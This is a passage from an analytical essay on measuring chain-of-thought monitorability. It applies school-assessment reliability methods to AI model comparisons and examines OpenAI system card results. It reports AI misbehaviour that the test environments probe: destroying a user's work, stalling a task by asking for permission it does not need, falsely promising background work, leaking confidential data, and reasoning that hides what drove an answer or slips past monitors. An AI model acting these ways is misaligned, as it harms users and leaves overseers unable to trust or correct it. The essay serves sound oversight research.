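| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

The 22 environments in the invented example are well within this range. For the Californian assessment, Brennan gives nine tasks, because eight fall slightly short of 0.80. He gives ten for absolute scores, only one more, because the tasks were similar in difficulty. The invented environments differ far more in difficulty, so absolute scores need more than twice as many.

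Some of the assessment's supporters objected that the tasks were not similar enough to one another. Shavelson and colleagues replied that making them more alike could make them less representative of the subject, and that even closely matched tasks produced different rankings. In one investigation, students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six mystery boxes. Although the boxes all tested the same kind of knowledge, students who did well on one often did worse on another. Closely matched tasks therefore aren't always redundant, and testers should measure the correlation between them instead of assuming it.

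Another objection was that most students had done each task only once, so some of the variation might have come from students having a bad day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, acknowledges this criticism of the earlier interpretation. There was already a sign of this problem in the 1993 report. When 26 students repeated two science tasks several months later, the interaction among student, task and occasion made up 59% of the variation, compared with 32% for student and task alone.

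The same uncertainty arises for a model with only one batch of runs in each environment. Running extra batches usually takes less work than building new environments, so it makes sense to find out first how much of the variation is noise.

The number of tasks also depends on what the examiners want to rank. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that ranking schools with a coefficient of 0.80 would require testing either 25 students per school on ten tasks or 100 students per school on five. Someone comparing developers instead of individual models could similarly test more models from each developer in fewer environments, if enough models existed.

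The practical obstacle in schools was time. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a dependable score in the Californian assessment would take two and a half hours of testing per student, at 15 minutes per task. Models can work through many environments at once, so for monitorability the main constraint is more likely to be the effort of building environments with trustworthy labels.

### Planning a comparison

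A developer can use these calculations to plan a test in five steps.

1. State the claim. Decide whether the score should rank models or compare one with a threshold, and which task types, environments and monitors the conclusion should cover. Choose the smallest gap that would change a decision.

2. Run a crossed pilot, in which every model takes every environment and every monitor reads every transcript. Eight models, three types with four environments each, and two monitors would produce 192 scores. The models should be about as similar as those the developer will later compare. The developer should also divide each model's runs into batches, to separate interaction from noise.

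3. Estimate the components and their uncertainty. Check a sample of the labels before doing so, since a labelling fault that affects some models more than others will look like an interaction.

4. Project the error for each affordable design, using pessimistic values for the components as well as the best estimates. If the pessimistic values imply that no affordable design could detect the chosen gap, the developer should narrow the claim or accept that the test can't settle it.

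5. Spend on the largest error term, allowing for cost. *Reliability* recommends looking for the combination of items and raters that gives the highest coefficient for a given budget, and assumes that items are cheap and raters expensive. For monitorability the costs are probably reversed.

In the second invented case, with fixed types, the largest error comes from having only one monitor. Doubling the environments from 24 to 48 would raise the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.81, while keeping 24 environments and adding a second monitor would raise it to 0.84. With two monitors, the environment and residual terms together contribute more error than the monitor term, so the developer should then consider building new environments.

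## What published comparisons between models support

OpenAI's system cards often explain why a score changed, though they don't contain the numbers needed for a decision study. Readers can sort the explanations into model, environment and monitor effects to judge how much of a published difference comes from the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had average chain-of-thought monitorability comparable to that of the other GPT-5 models. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI had already stopped using the faulty Anti-Scheming and Memory environments. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's score fell in two environments, Health Queries: Evidence Field and Health Queries: Patient Opinion.

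### Two falls with different causes

In Evidence Field, the intervention gives the model an extra field of evidence, and a grader checks whether its final answer resembles a reference answer. If it doesn't, the monitor should clear the run. The monitor cleared slightly fewer of these runs for GPT-5.5 than for earlier models. When OpenAI's researchers read the false alarms, they found that GPT-5.5's reasoning had included the reference answer as a possibility but hadn't settled on it. The monitor flagged these runs even though its own output described the model's choice of answer as uncertain.

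The monitor's prompt includes the reference answer, and OpenAI concluded that this made the monitor too likely to treat a mention of an answer as a choice of that answer. Telling the monitor to work out the final answer first helped only a little. The affected runs were rare, and the score stayed at 96%.

In Patient Opinion, where the intervention is the patient's own diagnosis, the monitor missed more of the real cases. GPT-5.5's reasoning treated the diagnosis with caution, often raised the possibility that it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. Over many runs, though, the model was more likely to give the patient's diagnosis as its answer. OpenAI considered the monitor's verdicts reasonable and attributed the lower detection rate to the model's less faithful reasoning.

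An average score would not show this difference. In the invented figures below, an extra 10% of false alarms lowers g-mean2 as much as a similar rise in missed cases.

| | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| More false alarms | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| More missed cases | 0.805 | 0.95 | 0.765 |

Two such falls would together lower an equally weighted average over 20 environments by only 0.009, far below the minimum detectable difference of 0.07 in the earlier example with 22 environments. A "comparable" average is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

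A second monitor, reading the same transcripts, could have separated the two causes. These scores are also invented:

| Environment | Monitor | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Field | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Evidence Field | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Patient Opinion | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Patient Opinion | 2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | −0.15 |

The fall in Evidence Field appears with only one monitor, so it belongs to the part of the residual specific to a combination of model, environment and monitor. The fall in Patient Opinion appears with both monitors, which suggests that the evidence is missing from the text. Ideally, the second monitor would also use a different prompt, because any model that sees the reference answer might make the same mistake.

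OpenAI calls both falls genuine regressions, which fits its definition of monitorability because that definition requires the monitor to understand the reasoning. But the fall in Patient Opinion is better evidence about GPT-5.5 itself than the fall in Evidence Field. Even in Evidence Field, the monitor can't be the whole cause, because it was the same for every model. Unless the fall was due to chance, GPT-5.5's reasoning must have triggered the monitor's mistake more often than other models' did, perhaps by discussing more answers that GPT-5.5 went on to reject.

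### Opposite changes behind a steady average

The next release shows how much can change while the average stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives similar averages for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although several environments moved in opposite directions. OpenAI had also added three outcome-property environments:

- Destructive Actions tests whether a coding agent damages changes in the user's workspace that it should have protected.
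- Confirmation Consent tests whether an agent avoids a task by asking for permission it doesn't need.
- Background Work tests whether a model promises to keep working after its reply when it has no means of doing so.

| Environment | Change for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive Actions | Large rise | Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly |
| Patient Opinion | Rise | Sol more often connects the patient's diagnosis with its own conclusion |
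| Flaky Tools and Impossible Coding Tasks | Fall | The misconduct often becomes clear only in the final response, which the monitor can't see |
| Scruples | Fall | Sol is less likely to mention that the user's suggestion influenced it, and it writes less |
| Background Work | Fall | Sol rarely made such promises, and the remaining cases were unusually hard to detect |

Most of these explanations concern what the model wrote, so they suggest an interaction between model and environment. Sol would be easier than GPT-5.5 to monitor for deleting files in coding tasks, but harder to monitor for presenting unverified work as finished.

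The fall in Background Work is much less certain because each of Sol's results there is based on only two to five positive cases. OpenAI warns that its error bars can be misleadingly small when the monitor catches no positive cases. It calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the observed cases and recalculating the score. If the monitor missed all of three positive cases, every sample would also contain only misses, and the error bar would have no width. An exact 95% interval for the true positive rate in that example would run from 0 to 0.71.

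### Equal effort or equal length

Sol scores lower than GPT-5.5 in Scruples, and much of the gap comes from Sol's shorter reasoning. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed substantially, but a small difference remained.

Longer reasoning generally raises the score, so a name such as "GPT-6 Astra" doesn't fully identify what was measured. The score applies to a model at a stated reasoning effort, and two models set to "medium" effort can produce very different amounts of text. The invented scores below show how much reasoning length can matter. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

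| Length of reasoning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Suppose model A writes 1,000 tokens at medium effort and model B writes 4,000. Their scores differ by 0.25 at equal effort, but by only 0.05 or 0.02 at equal length, depending on which length is used. Most of the 0.25 gap comes from how much A writes, and the rest from how informative its text is.

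A company that runs both models at medium effort should use the larger gap, because its monitor will have only the shorter text. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model has become more euphemistic should compare texts of equal length. But matching length can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, because a model that writes less since it can do more of the work without writing is harder to monitor.

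GPT-6 Astra seems able to solve harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. In tests that OpenAI published in Astra's system card, AISI estimated how hard a competition problem each model could solve half the time without any written reasoning. The limit was about 31 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

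The trend may continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The conclusion is based on two imperfect proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its control over what it writes in its reasoning. The study reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes.

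Matching by length also doesn't settle how to treat empty chains of thought, which Astra produces more often than Sol. Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90 on non-empty chains, and that 20% of both positive and negative runs have no reasoning. If the monitor never flags an empty chain, its true positive rate falls to 0.64, its true negative rate rises to 0.92, and g-mean2 drops from 0.72 to 0.59. Excluding the empty chains would restore g-mean2 to 0.72, but a deployed monitor would still have to handle them.

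### The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI found that Astra's average chain-of-thought monitorability on its ordinary suite was lower than Sol's at most lengths, with a smaller gap at greater lengths. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also did significantly worse on Astra at most lengths, while one that saw only actions did better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that models like Astra could evade monitors, and bases this warning largely on separate tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

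At medium effort, Astra scored lower in "almost all" environments, but OpenAI gives the individual results as charts, without a table of scores or a count. Lower scores across many environments are still better evidence than a lower average, because a single unusual environment can't produce them. If there were ten independent environments and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would fall only about 1% of the time. If the ten were five pairs of near-copies, scores would fall in at least four of the five pairs 19% of the time.

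The comparison at equal length is more mixed.

| Environment | Astra compared with Sol at greater, equal lengths |
|---|---|
| ShadeArena | Gap largely closes |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Gap closes, and Astra scores slightly higher |
| Confirmation Consent | Astra scores slightly higher |
| Destructive Actions | Astra remains lower |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Astra remains lower |

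At shorter lengths, excluding empty chains, Astra was no worse than Sol in Missing Evidence and only slightly worse in ShadeArena. It remained worse in Impossible Coding Tasks, mostly because of the monitor's threshold. OpenAI doesn't regard the two small gains in the table as meaningful. In Confirmation Consent, the two models' lengths barely overlapped, there were few positive cases, and the monitor and grader often disagreed about what counted. In Impossible Coding Tasks, Sol lost points because some of its honest runs looked suspicious, such as when it tried a hack and then reverted it.

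This comparison is more trustworthy than the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking because the review covered gains as well as losses. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI described a manual review only of the environments where scores had fallen. There is strong evidence that Astra at medium effort gives this monitor less useful information in this suite. The evidence that Astra's reasoning is less informative per word is weaker, because it comes mainly from two environments.

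GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than GPT-5.5 in both of those environments. Astra's fall might therefore partly reverse an unusual improvement, and without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Astra is also below GPT-5.5. The Patient Opinion score fell with GPT-5.5, rose with Sol and fell again with Astra, so a reader who saw only one release could easily mistake a fluctuation for a trend.

OpenAI's explanation, that an intervention changes Astra's answers without visibly entering its reasoning, also fits only one of the two environments, Patient Opinion. Destructive Actions is an outcome-property environment and has no intervention, so it remains unclear why the score fell there.

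The choice of monitor may also have exaggerated Astra's decline. For Astra's card, OpenAI replaced GPT-5 Thinking with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. If it used Sol for both sides of the comparison, as its description implies, Sol was reading its own reasoning as well as Astra's. Anwar and colleagues' analysis implies that a model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour from its own text. The advantage can't have been overwhelming, since the monitor misjudged some of Sol's honest coding runs. Running GPT-5 Thinking on both sets of transcripts would show how much this advantage matters.

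The higher scores from actions alone offset less of the decline than they appear to. OpenAI considers the gains in Patient Opinion and GPQA Encoded real, because Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often. So in Patient Opinion, Astra's answers became more open while its reasoning became less informative. In ShadeArena, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra was no more honest there, but it was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

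In two other environments, OpenAI traced Astra's higher action-only scores to errors the monitor made on Sol's runs. For Confirmation Consent at medium effort, the difference came mostly from two missed cases. OpenAI attributes these errors to Sol's confusing or suspicious chains of thought, which an action-only monitor isn't supposed to see. Either the explanation is loosely worded or the monitor saw more than it should have.

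### Reading the cards as a series

Each card compares a new model with at least one older model under the same conditions. Those conditions change between cards, so a reader can't combine results from different cards into one continuous record.

| Model | Change to the suite | Monitor | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 24 environments | GPT-5 Thinking | Somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking, slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking |
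| GPT-5.5 | Anti-Scheming and Memory removed | GPT-5 Thinking | Comparable to the other GPT-5 models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three environments added | GPT-5 Thinking | Similar to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Additions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol | Below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths |

Smaller rules changed too. OpenAI's revised filter for intervention problems makes scores from before April 2026 hard to compare with later ones. The minimum number of positive cases is three in the Guan and colleagues release and in Astra's card, but two in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. A result based on two cases could therefore appear in the GPT-5.6 card but not in Astra's.

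Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. If monitorability fell by 0.04 in each of three releases, and the suite could detect only differences of 0.07 or more, OpenAI might correctly report no detectable change each time, even though the total fall was 0.12. Comparing every new model with the same older model, using the same environments and monitor, would make such a decline much easier to detect. OpenAI added to the published record on November 17 with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

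### What outsiders would need

To work out how much of the variation in OpenAI's scores comes from the model and how much from the environment, an outside analyst would need a score for every combination of model, environment, monitor and reasoning effort. The analyst would also need to know how many cases each score is based on and how much it changes when OpenAI repeats the test.

| Needed for the analysis | What OpenAI's cards provide |
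|---|---|
| Scores by model and environment | Charts, with no table. Astra's charts by length leave out environments where either model had too few reportable results |
| Scores from several monitors | One monitor in each card, with three views of the runs |
| Numbers of eligible problems and positive cases | Minimum requirements, but actual counts only occasionally, as for Background Work |
| Repeated batches | Error bars, but no scores for separate batches |
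| True positive and true negative rates | Suite averages for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, and details for some environments where scores changed |
| Length of reasoning | Charts of scores against length, but no figure for the share of empty chains |

The lack of a second monitor is the most serious gap, because an analyst could estimate scores from the charts but can't estimate the interaction between model and monitor. Error bars don't help with this, because they show only how much chance affected the score in each environment.

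Publishing the table would probably take little extra work. The example program that Guan and colleagues released already saves samples and summaries to disk, and a table of scores wouldn't reveal private reasoning. OpenAI has reported results for seven main models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. If it ran all seven through the same 20 environments, the residual mean square would have a standard error of about 13% of its value, enough to estimate the minimum detectable difference to within about 7%. The mean square for models would be much less precise, with a standard error of 58%, and would describe only differences among OpenAI's own models.

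There is less published evidence for comparing models from different developers. The evidence on Google's models comes from research papers by Emmons and colleagues and by Engels and colleagues, and METR could study Anthropic's Claude only through summaries of its reasoning. To compare several developers' models in one table, the developers would need to agree on the test environments and at least two monitors, and give the monitors equally complete reasoning.

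Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI has reported on it in more detail than many readers could check, since outside testers often can't see the reasoning. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days with Astra's visible chain of thought but no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.
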